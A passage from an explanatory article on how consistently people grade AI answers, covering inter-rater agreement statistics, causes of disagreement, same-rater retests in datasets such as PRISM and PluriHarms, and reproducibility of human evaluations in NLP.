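|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Compare professional work | 3 | Better, as good, worse | 71% between experts |
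| Borgohain and Mariathas | Check a health answer against a criterion | Usually 2 | Met, not met | No split in 77.5% of cases |
| Zhang and colleagues (MultiPref) | Compare chatbot answers | 4 | Significantly or slightly better, tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues (HelpSteer2) | Score two chatbot answers | 3 to 5 | 1 to 5 for each answer | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Wang and colleagues | Compare replies in a social scene | 3 or more | A, B, both good, both poor | All three agree on 39% |
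| Subasic and colleagues | Judge the next line of a conversation | 5 | Five, three or two levels | All five agree on about 25%; kappa 0.33 |
| Tiwari | Score GPT-2's answers | 9 | 0 to 100 | Correlation 0.967 |

### Why these rates cannot be ranked

The figures in the table depend heavily on how each programme collected and counted its grades, so they don't necessarily show that GPT-2's raters were the most careful or that UPHELD's were the least.

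Larger panels are unanimous much less often, even when individual raters are equally consistent. If each rater independently picks the more popular of two verdicts 80% of the time, two raters agree on 68% of items, three are unanimous on 52%, and five are unanimous on 33%. Because the panels differed in size, the unanimity rates of 39% in Social Arena and 25% in UPHELD do not show which raters agreed more. In Social Arena, exactly two of the three raters agreed on another 52.5% of items, so on average a pair of raters agreed about 57% of the time.

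More options make agreement by luck less likely, but only if raters use them. Wang and colleagues point out that three people guessing evenly among four verdicts would all agree 6.25% of the time, less than a sixth of the observed rate. But their raters voted unevenly, giving 39% of votes to A, 44% to B and 17% to the two kinds of tie. People guessing in those proportions would all agree about 14% of the time. On the same assumption, the 57% agreement between pairs of raters corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.3, which hardly supports the paper's description of "a high level of annotation consistency".

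The agreement rate also depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose two raters prefer the same answer on 40 of 100 items and opposite answers on 10. Both call a tie on 20 items, and only one does on the other 30. They give the same verdict on 60% of items. If the researcher drops every item that either rater called a tie, agreement rises to 80%. If each item where only one rater called a tie counts as half an agreement, it is 75%. Because of ties, the formula in the previous section, which derives a rater's accuracy from the agreement rate, does not apply to GDPval's 71%. The formula assumes two options, but GDPval's experts could also judge two pieces of work equally good.

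HealthBench's raw agreement of about 78% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38, because 77% of the verdicts were "met". The macro F1 score measures how well one physician's verdicts reproduce another's, giving the rarer verdict "not met" as much weight as "met". It is about 0.69 on these figures, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite values from 0.57 to 0.73 for different themes in the dataset.

Agreement rates also depend on whether a paper compares raters with each other or with a consensus. Where Social Arena had a majority verdict, the average rater agreed with it 81% of the time, while pairs of raters agreed 57% of the time across all items. The first figure is higher partly because a rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Wang and colleagues also had randomly chosen raters judge 152 items on which three experts had settled the answers, and these raters matched the experts 84% of the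 time. That is compatible with the much lower agreement between ordinary raters.

Many programmes also remove some of the disagreement before they publish. Social Arena discards the 8.3% of items on which all three raters differ, which alone would raise agreement between pairs of raters from 57% to 62%. Its internal reviewers also checked a sample of each rater's work, and the team deleted a rater's whole batch if less than 75% of the sample passed. NVIDIA left pairs with high disagreement out of the public version of HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues put them back for their analysis, which increased the dataset from about 10,000 pairs to 12,000. Removing outlying raters doesn't always help, though. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, HealthBench's disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, because the disagreement did not come from a few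 people.

Agreement can depend as much on the choice of items as on the choice of raters. UPHELD includes random replies and rewordings of the scriptwriter's own line as controls, and raters agreed most on these. A dataset with more such controls would have a higher agreement rate, although the raters would be no better at telling two competent models apart.

Like the ICC, the correlation between two raters depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, it is

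variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of a rater's errors)

Raters' scores correlate more strongly when the answers vary more in quality. Suppose each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 27 points, the correlation between raters is 0.967, the same as in Tiwari's study. If that standard deviation is only 5 points, the correlation drops to 0.5. The small version of GPT-2 often fails completely at mathematics and reasoning, so its answers may well have ranged from useless to correct. This is a likely explanation for the high correlation, but Tiwari does not report the spread of the scores. The study's intraclass correlation of 0.996 is for the average of all nine raters, which corresponds to 0.967 for one rater by the Spearman–Brown formula.

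*Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average intraclass correlation of about 0.78 for people judging simulated conversations. The same caution applies here, because the researchers had deliberately made some of the conversations vague, emotional or culturally mismatched, which gave the raters large differences to detect. Even so, the raters correctly identified which of these problems a conversation had only about 68% of the time.

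Agreement rates are useful for comparing two versions of the same grading programme when the kind of items, panel size, answer options and statistic stay the same. A developer who rewrites the instructions and regrades a random half of the batch can learn something from a rise in kappa, but would learn little about either group of raters by comparing that kappa with one from another company's paper.

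### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the requests and answers in pairs where raters preferred opposite answers, leaving out pairs with only slight preferences. The disputed pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters found one answer significantly better while others found the other significantly better. The researchers drew up ten categories of causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset.

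| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
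| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, made-up facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 160% because raters can disagree about a pair of answers for several reasons. One request in HelpSteer2 told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's strengths in the first person, and the other showed a command prompt and asked what to do next. A rater who wanted a description and a rater who wanted a simulation would choose differently, and both readings fit the request. In MultiPref, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53.

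Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preference rather than error, since more than 75% involve things like length, technical level or an unclear request. The examples make this plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Three of the authors inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and agreed moderately with one another (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Raters may split over two answers of different lengths because they have firm tastes, or because some read the short answer and skimmed the long one. They may also split by chance. If four raters have no real preference and each tosses a coin, they will split on seven pairs out of eight on average.

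HealthBench allows a closer look at where disagreement comes from, because each physician graded many cases. Borgohain and Mariathas find that differences in how strict physicians are overall explain 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to variation from one occasion to the next. These two sources account for less than that, because the model has no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't.

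The disagreement rate gives a better estimate. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians differ, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.181, so disagreement makes up roughly 61% of it. Some of this disagreement comes from physicians' stable habits. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a personal standard for each criterion, the share due to the criterion fell by half, which suggests that personal standards explain about 8% of the variation. Together with severity, these standards would account for about a sixth of the disagreement. The psychiatrist who wanted every answer to include an explicit reminder about AI had such a habit.

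Missing information explains some of the remaining disagreement. In a separate process, physicians working as a group had sorted some of HealthBench's questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question left out relevant facts or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself, and on 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles a medical question well even when the question is unsettled.

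This is a good reason to supply missing facts before grading, but it doesn't prove that doing so would halve the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas compared different questions, not the same question with and without the missing facts, and the criteria may have differed too. The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty, answer length and the wording of the criterion also explain very little.

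A small panel cannot show how widely people agree that a conversation is safe. If 95% of people consider it safe, two raters will disagree 9.5% of the time. If only half do, they will disagree 50% of the time, so a single disagreement could easily come from either kind of conversation. The DICES safety ratings, mentioned in the previous section, include 123 raters for every conversation, enough to estimate the share who consider it safe to within about nine percentage points. The dataset also records the raters' gender, age and ethnicity, so researchers can check whether opinions differ between these groups.

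Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compared ratings of chatbot safety across demographic groups and found that some groups judged significantly differently from others. Carelessness alone would not produce that pattern unless some groups were more careless than others. But the groups do not necessarily differ in values. One group may recognise a slang term or a veiled insult that another misses, in which case members of the second group share an error. Even when groups have the same average rating, individuals within them may hold firm and opposite views.

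### Opinion or poor measurement

Researchers who call themselves perspectivists argue that much disagreement is legitimate and that datasets should preserve it. A majority vote discards the minority's view, and training can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predict nearly as strong a preference when raters are divided as when they agree, so a model trained on those rewards learns to satisfy one side.

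Automatic graders also usually pick a winner when people disagree about which response is better. In MultiPref, a language model used as a judge picked one in 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and in 73.1% of those on which they agreed. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in WildBench, a test that uses real requests to chatbots. In 21 of its 50 most divisive requests, one model complied and another refused, and the test's automatic judge rated the complying model higher every time. A model would therefore lose points if its company had designed it to refuse whenever a substantial minority of people consider a request unsafe.

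The opposing view is that many splits would disappear if the grading were better. Raters overlook errors, receive vague instructions and grade answers to questions that lack essential facts. The HealthBench results support this view. So does the last row of the table of causes, where 14% to 24% of the disputed pairs included an answer with an error or broken output that some raters may have missed. Keeping a grade that missed an error as a minority perspective would teach a model that people hold opposing views about a fact. Chew and colleagues' four raters later rejected some of their own labels, which also shows that a grade does not always reflect the rater's opinion.

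Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose interpreting disagreement according to the kind of task. When people count how often a name occurs in a document, a disagreement means someone has miscounted. When they identify what a blurry photograph shows, careful people can differ somewhat. When they decide whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so their differences are part of the result. Kraus and Kroll still object to keeping every grade, because tired or confused raters add errors to subjective tasks too.

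They also warn against forcing agreement. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by type of violence under very detailed rules. The raters agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, in the same category as a crime drama about a Texas Ranger. Few viewers would have grouped the two together, so the rules had made the ratings more reliable but less valid.

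Sorting by task works less well for overall grades of AI answers, because one verdict can combine all these kinds of judgment. Two raters who compare answers about a medicine may differ because one missed a wrong dose, because one prefers short answers, or because one thinks the model should have refused. All three disagreements are recorded the same way, as one vote for A and one for B. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) therefore classifies the sources of disagreement instead of the tasks. It finds these sources in the data, the task design and the rater, and notes that they interact. For instance, people from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently. The paper also separates systematic from random variation, since a model can learn to predict only the systematic part.

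Attempts to predict where raters will disagree have had limited success so far. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to estimate how widely people's opinions of an answer vary. Given one pair of answers on which raters had strongly opposed preferences and one on which they did not, the best model identified the more divisive pair about 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%. In HealthBench, predictions from simple features such as word count reached 58%, and those from numerical representations of the full text were no better than chance. Better predictions would not settle the dispute, because a model could predict disagreement well by learning that raters often miss errors in long calculations.

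### Data that would tell them apart

A single round of grading cannot distinguish differences of opinion from random choice, even with thousands of raters. Suppose half the people in one population firmly prefer answer A and the rest firmly prefer B, while in another population nobody has a preference and everyone tosses a coin. A large panel from either population will split about evenly. If the same people grade the pair again after forgetting it, everyone in the first population will repeat their choice, but only about half of the second will.

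Repeat grading does not expose stable misunderstandings, such as a rater's belief that a correct dose is too high. To detect these, researchers can show the rater the relevant evidence and ask for a new verdict. The evidence should come from a source the rater trusts, and researchers should not hint at the answer they expect, since raters may also change their verdict because of pressure. To test whether missing facts cause disagreement, researchers can randomly assign raters to see either the original question or a version that adds those facts, then compare how often raters disagree within each group.

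| Reason for the split | Same rater grades again | Rater sees evidence of an error | Researchers supply missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary slip | Verdict often changes | Rater corrects the verdict | Little change |
| Stable false belief | Verdict stays | Rater corrects the verdict | Little change |
| Gap in the question | Verdict may change or stay | No error to show | Raters split less often |
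| Different values or tastes | Verdict stays | Verdict stays | Raters still split |

An increase in agreement is harder to interpret when it comes from clearer instructions than when it comes from supplying missing facts. If a developer tells raters to prefer the shorter of two equally correct answers, they will largely stop disagreeing about length, but they will be reporting the developer's preference and their own tastes won't have changed. Their ratings are fine for checking whether a model follows the company's style guide, but misleading for learning what users like.

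Having many grades from each rater can partly make up for the lack of repeat grades. If someone who chose the short answer in fifty earlier pairs also chooses it in the next one, the choice is probably a preference and not a slip. The personal standards that HealthBench physicians apply to each criterion are evidence of this type, but they leave most of the disagreement unexplained, and no physician in the dataset graded the same case twice. Extrapolating from a study of pathologists reading biopsies, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that random variation in each physician's own grading could make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained part. They consider repeat grading by the same physicians the most urgent next step, because it would limit how much any other explanation could account for.

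## What happens when the same person grades the same answer twice

Self-contradiction by one grader is stronger evidence of error than disagreement between two, since two people who grade an answer differently may both be reporting their opinions accurately. If one person gives an answer 10 points out of 100 and later gives it 100, at most one score can match a settled opinion, unless the person changed their mind in between. The contradiction doesn't show which score is wrong, and the person may have no settled opinion at all.

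Repeat grades also help estimate how often a single grade matches the rater's usual preference. The formula that converts two raters' agreement into the accuracy of one also works for one rater on two occasions, if "right" means the choice this rater would usually make. A rater who repeats their first choice on 68% of pairs follows their usual preference about 80% of the time. This assumes that the rater doesn't remember the first choice and that all the pairs are about equally hard.

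A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will still pass a retest, even if the developer meant something else.

### What a retest has to control

The main threat to a retest is that raters may remember their first grade and repeat it. A second grading after a few minutes may therefore make a person's judgment look more stable than it is. A long delay can make it look less stable, because people learn things and change their minds. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML on whether human grades express real preferences, recommends at least 20 other items between the two gradings, or one to two weeks for a thorough study.

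In pairwise comparison, a rater who always picks the answer on the left will repeat every verdict if the layout stays the same and reverse every verdict if the researcher swaps the answers. Swapping reveals this habit, which an exact repeat would not, but a changed verdict could then come from the new layout rather than from a change in the rater's judgment. With direct rating, the researcher should show the answer alongside the same other answers both times, since an ordinary answer can look good beside three bad ones. Few people choose the same point twice on a 100-point slider, so the researcher must also decide how large a difference counts as a contradiction.

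### Answers without opinions

The idea that people may answer without having an opinion comes from political surveys. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one interview was a poor guide to their answer in the next. On a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business, answers four years apart were about as similar as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made them less similar. Converse concluded that some people held firm views while many others answered more or less at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who do have opinions.

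Psychologists have described a milder case, the constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One sign of it is that people who choose one gamble over another sometimes put a higher price on the one they rejected.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to the grading of AI answers. They argue that developers have worked hard on how to combine people's preferences without first checking that the grades reflect preferences. A grade that reflects no opinion should not count as a minority view. But if someone's grades are unstable and still favor answer A three times out of four, they consider it defensible to train a model on that weak preference.

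### Near-repeats in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and collected 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own messages and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). These raters saw only the requests and imagined that the chatbot would answer helpfully and accurately.

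Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms has planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-repeats. A program turned each message into numbers that represent its meaning, then scored the similarity of two messages, with 1 for identical texts. The cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of such differences. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

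The 36% is too high, because many of the paired requests differ in harm. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests, with 90 to 100 people rating each pair. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two versions of each in the final set. Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of the seven pairs to be equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected one request to score higher. In one of these four pairs, one request asks how a school records its pupils' grades, and the other asks which personal details it records. In 106 of the 392 observations on the four pairs, the rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. These 106 are counted as inconsistencies in the 36%, even though the scores differed in the direction the researchers expected.

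On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of observations differed by more than 30 points, which is a better estimate of how often wording alone changes a verdict. The largest gap came from two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One rater gave 100 to a version that mentions "ignoring alarms" and 0 to a version about suppressing automatic shutdown. But raters on average scored the first version 15 points higher, so many of them may have found it more reckless. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, the two versions averaged 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. A shared reaction to the wording doesn't explain those differences, because it would have moved the averages apart too.

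In 7.9% of observations on the four pairs that were not equivalent, the rater scored the two texts in the wrong order by more than 15 points. A single researcher had decided which order was correct. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. In a follow-up survey, two of 15 participants (about 13%) scored equivalent texts at least 15 points apart.

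The 20% for PRISM is uncertain for another reason. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report a rate of about 55% at the same cut-off, from 43,933 pairs instead of 683. PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers to one message. A search that compares only the messages would pair those answers with each other, though people ought to score different answers differently. This could explain both the size of the larger pool and its high rate. Even in the smaller pool, 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical messages but answers that were not identical. The paper states that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, but this therefore does not show that a typical rater contradicts themselves more than half the time.

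### The 44 exact repeats

The most direct evidence is 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same message. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four types, each with its own remedy.

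| Type | Meaning | Cases | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 (57%) | A correct explanation of a treasure-hunting game gets 89 and 15 | Exclude the grade or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and different things stand out each time | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model gets 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the grade with caution |
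| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's message gets 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the matter but has not made up their mind | 1 (2%) | A reply that agrees with a remark about insurrection gets 63 and 85 | Use the grade for training |

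These cases show that raters can contradict themselves badly, but not how often they do. Ghafouri and colleagues selected only pairs that differed by at least 15 points, and acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common each type is among all grades. The cases also aren't all independent. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 make three inconsistent pairs, so one person's grades for one greeting may account for three of the 44 cases.

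Some of the contradictions may come from the rating screen. After the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same greeting twice. Some of the repeated answers may therefore have appeared together on one screen rather than on separate occasions, although neither paper mentions this possibility. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, from people who had not moved the slider. Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of 50, and the greeting is one of them. Someone who sees two identical greetings might well rate one and leave the other at 50, but that would not explain the scores of 10 and 100.

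The classification is also open to doubt because Ghafouri and colleagues did it themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 about opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern follows largely from how they sorted the cases, though they take it as support for their scheme. They also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

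The pattern also fits poorly with their wider argument that these failures are common in the value judgments that matter most for AI. Only 4 of the 44 cases concern values, and none of those is a non-attitude. Greetings probably dominate because models repeat short stock phrases word for word. A developer could drop every greeting from the training data and lose very little.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

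The paper's most striking claim is that leaving out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms requests. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency differently. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

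A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all requests. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. They then simulated panels of five raters, counting a request as harmful if at least three scores were above 50, and compared the verdicts with and without the high-ratio raters.

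The ratio does not measure whether a rater would give the same request the same score twice. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe requests, so a rater who gives 20 to the mild requests on a theme and 90 to the severe ones gets a high ratio, even if they would repeat every score a week later. A rater who gives nearly 100 to everything on a dangerous theme gets a low ratio. Scores stop at 100, so strict raters have less room to vary, and this alone could produce part of the link between consistency and severity. Dividing by the rater's own variance corrects for someone who scores every request near 100, but not for someone who does so only on dangerous themes. In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the ratio that raters' traits don't explain, and differences between raters account for only about a ninth.

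The 18.6% figure is also less striking than it seems. The filter removes half of the raters, not just a few bad ones. According to an appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts change when the panels come only from the more consistent half, and 11 change when they come only from the less consistent half. The 17 changes are 11.3% of the verdicts and the combined 28 are 18.7%, so the published figure may add the two comparisons together. Most PluriHarms requests are borderline by design, so if one half of the raters scores 13 points higher, some verdicts will cross the threshold of 50 whatever the reason for the gap. A comparison with random halves of the raters would show how many verdicts change by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

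### Inattention and noise models

Some of the contradictions may come from raters not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that contradictions persist among people who passed attention checks, and that they depend on wording and content. The PluriHarms checks were three items that told raters to choose a score in a certain range, and Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed at least one. The remaining 100 gave clearly harmful requests an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7, so it's unlikely that many of them clicked through without reading. But the median session lasted 65 minutes, and a person could pass three checks and still skim a dozen requests. The link with content doesn't rule out inattention either, since people may well pay less attention to greetings.

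Another objection is that statistical models can already account for inconsistent raters by estimating each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data, but argue that a single noise term does not distinguish a grade that contains no information from one that depends on how the question was asked. They add that standard noise models are badly suited to errors that tend to be lenient.

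The point about leniency is weak, because a model with a severity term for each rater, such as the one Chew and colleagues propose, can correct for consistent leniency. The point about information is stronger, because however good the model is, an unexpected grade could be a slip or a firm opinion if the rater graded the answer only once.

### Three planned retests

Studies that planned their repeats are smaller but easier to interpret. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who repeated a comparison after three days preferred the same response 68% of the time. The preference held in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when the rater had first called one response "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) when the rater had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance. Raters could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the changes may not be reversals.

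The researchers dropped the slight preferences and tested their reward model on 291 strong ones. The model predicted 73% of them correctly, about as often as the raters repeated their own strong preferences. A model could score higher than that, because errors in either of a rater's two choices can lower self-agreement, while a prediction is compared with only one choice. By the formula above, 74% self-agreement means that about 85% of choices follow the rater's usual preference, so a model could reach that accuracy by always predicting that preference.

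Judgments of similarity were much more stable. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how alike two AI answers to the same question were, on a five-point scale. They rated overall similarity in one round and, a day later, similarity of meaning and of form separately. In each round, they saw three of their pairs a second time, with the two answers swapped and at least 12 other items in between. All 72 repeated ratings were within one point of the original, and 53 were identical. Two different raters came within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time. Raters may have remembered their first ratings, since a repeat could come about ten minutes after the original.

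*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) found both stable and unstable judgments in the same people. Audio descriptions tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. One professional describer for Italian and one for German graded descriptions written by AI models and by people, and each graded 90 of them twice. The paper does not give the delay between the two gradings. For the overall star rating, kappa between the first and second grading was 0.72 in Italian and 0.80 in German.

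The describers' labels for specific errors were less consistent. In Italian, kappa was 0.66 for English-sounding wording and 0.63 for actions attributed to the wrong character, but 0.26 for wrongly described actions and 0.19 for missing names. In German, it was 0.63 for wrong objects and 0.04 for confusing gaps between descriptions. Judging by the counts, the German describer marked about eight such gaps in each pass, but only one of them in both passes.

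### What separates stable tasks from unstable ones

Larger differences in quality are easier to judge the same way twice. The preference retest weakly supports this. In the film study, the German describer gave human descriptions an average of 4.1 stars and the two AI systems' descriptions 2.4 and 2.0. A half-star change between gradings will seldom obscure a gap this large, and such a wide spread in quality also raises kappa.

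Rios and colleagues suggest that objective errors are easier to mark consistently than subjective ones. That fits the results for grammar and for gaps in context, but not for wrongly described actions, which are also a question of fact and had kappas of only 0.26 and 0.45. The describers had to notice each fault without a prompt and then choose among 24 labels, some of which overlap. A person can give the same bad description two stars both times but name a different fault the second time.

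Consistency may also depend on how the researchers define the judgment. Qiu and colleagues described every point on their scale in writing and gave worked examples. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had to combine accuracy, tone, length and the use of their personal details into one preference, so a different one of these could decide their choice on another day.

Part of the contrast comes from how each study counts changes in ratings. One step on a five-point scale is as large as 25 points on a 100-point slider, so Ghafouri and colleagues would count as inconsistent a change that Qiu and colleagues treat as high stability. Even random ratings, spread evenly over five points, would fall within one point of each other 52% of the time. The delay between ratings also ranged from minutes to days, and none of these studies varied it while keeping the task the same, so nobody can yet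 tell how much of the stability in the similarity ratings came from raters remembering their earlier answers.

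## What happens when a whole evaluation is repeated with new raters

Regrading by the same person doesn't show whether an evaluation would still rank the same model first if other people had graded the answers. To test that, researchers repeat the whole evaluation with the same outputs, instructions and calculations but new raters. Most of these repeats come from ReproHum, a project in which labs around the world rerun published evaluations, and from ReproNLP, a yearly exercise in which labs report such reruns. (NLP stands for natural language processing, the field that builds and studies programs that handle human language.)

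### Few published evaluations can be repeated

Most papers leave out details that a second team would need to repeat an evaluation. For *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues searched a leading conference and a leading journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants. They removed papers with no new human evaluation and a few that would have cost over $2,000 to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors, which left 116. Only about 5% of these gave enough public information for a rerun.

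The researchers then wrote to the authors, and 39% replied, according to their companion paper, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023). With the authors' help, the number of usable papers rose to 20, or 17%, which the team rounds to "about 20%". Authors who replied but couldn't help had most often been graduate students who had since moved on, and nobody had kept the files.

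As a check, Belz and colleagues drew another 20 papers at random and looked for the outputs that raters had graded and the form they had filled in. One paper provided both, which is a weak basis for a percentage but matches the figure from the larger set. The 20 papers described 26 experiments, and the number of raters was clear in only 14 of them.

Newer papers are not much better documented. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 against a list of 20 details, such as how the researchers recruited raters and what they paid them. The median paper gave seven, even though vague mentions counted. About half the papers included the raters' guidelines, and 77% stated the number of raters, which was most often three. None included a calculation, made in advance, of how many items were needed to detect a difference. Mei and colleagues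 made a reporting slip themselves, giving their own agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% (kappa 0.51) in one place and 73% (kappa 0.54) in another.

### Flaws in the original experiments

ReproHum chose six experiments for its first round of reruns. While preparing them, the team found errors in five and was still finding more when it published *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*. A year later, Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) reported in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* that every experiment they had selected had flaws. They describe three kinds:

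- **Coding errors.** In one example, the researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs for raters to grade.
- **Departures from standard scientific practice.** Some researchers had excluded raters or answers without a rule set in advance.
- **Wrong numbers in the paper.** Some published results did not match the data.

The first kind can make a result meaningless, because the raters are grading something other than what the paper describes. The second lets researchers influence the result, perhaps without meaning to, if they see the answers before deciding which to drop.

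The sample is small but may well be better than average, because these authors had answered emails and kept their files. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, trace many such mistakes to steps researchers carry out by hand. They recommend defining the whole sequence of steps beforehand and automating as much of it as possible.

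Missing details also changed what ReproHum tests. Its early reruns copied the originals as exactly as possible, which often required long correspondence about small points. For later reruns, the coordinators filled each gap with an agreed solution and gave it to both labs repeating the experiment. They reasoned that a sound evaluation should survive minor changes, so the later reruns are a slightly harder test than an exact copy.

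### How CV* measures the distance between scores

Researchers used to call a reproduction a success or a failure without a common standard for either. Anya Belz's *QRA++* (2025) framework assesses scores, rankings and conclusions separately. For scores, it uses CV*, a measure Belz derived from metrology, the science of measurement, in *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP* (2022).

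An experiment on children's stories shows how it works. Five raters scored the readability of questions and answers about the stories from 1 to 5, and the program under test averaged 4.71. Five new raters gave the same program an average of 3.85. The calculation has five steps:

1. Subtract the lowest possible grade so that the scale starts at zero. The scores become 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Take their mean, which is 3.28.
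3. Take their standard deviation, 0.608. Two values tend to understate the true spread, so a standard correction (dividing by 0.798) raises this to 0.762.
4. Divide by the mean, which gives 0.2324.
5. Multiply by 1 + 1/(4n), where n is the number of scores, to correct for the small sample. With two scores, this factor is 1.125. As a percentage, the result is 26.14.

With two scores, the corrections almost cancel out, so CV* is about equal to the gap between the scores divided by their mean. Here, that is 0.86 / 3.28, or 26.2%.

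The first step matters because a grade of 1 is the worst possible grade, not one unit of quality. Without that step, the same two scores would have a CV* of only 20.0.

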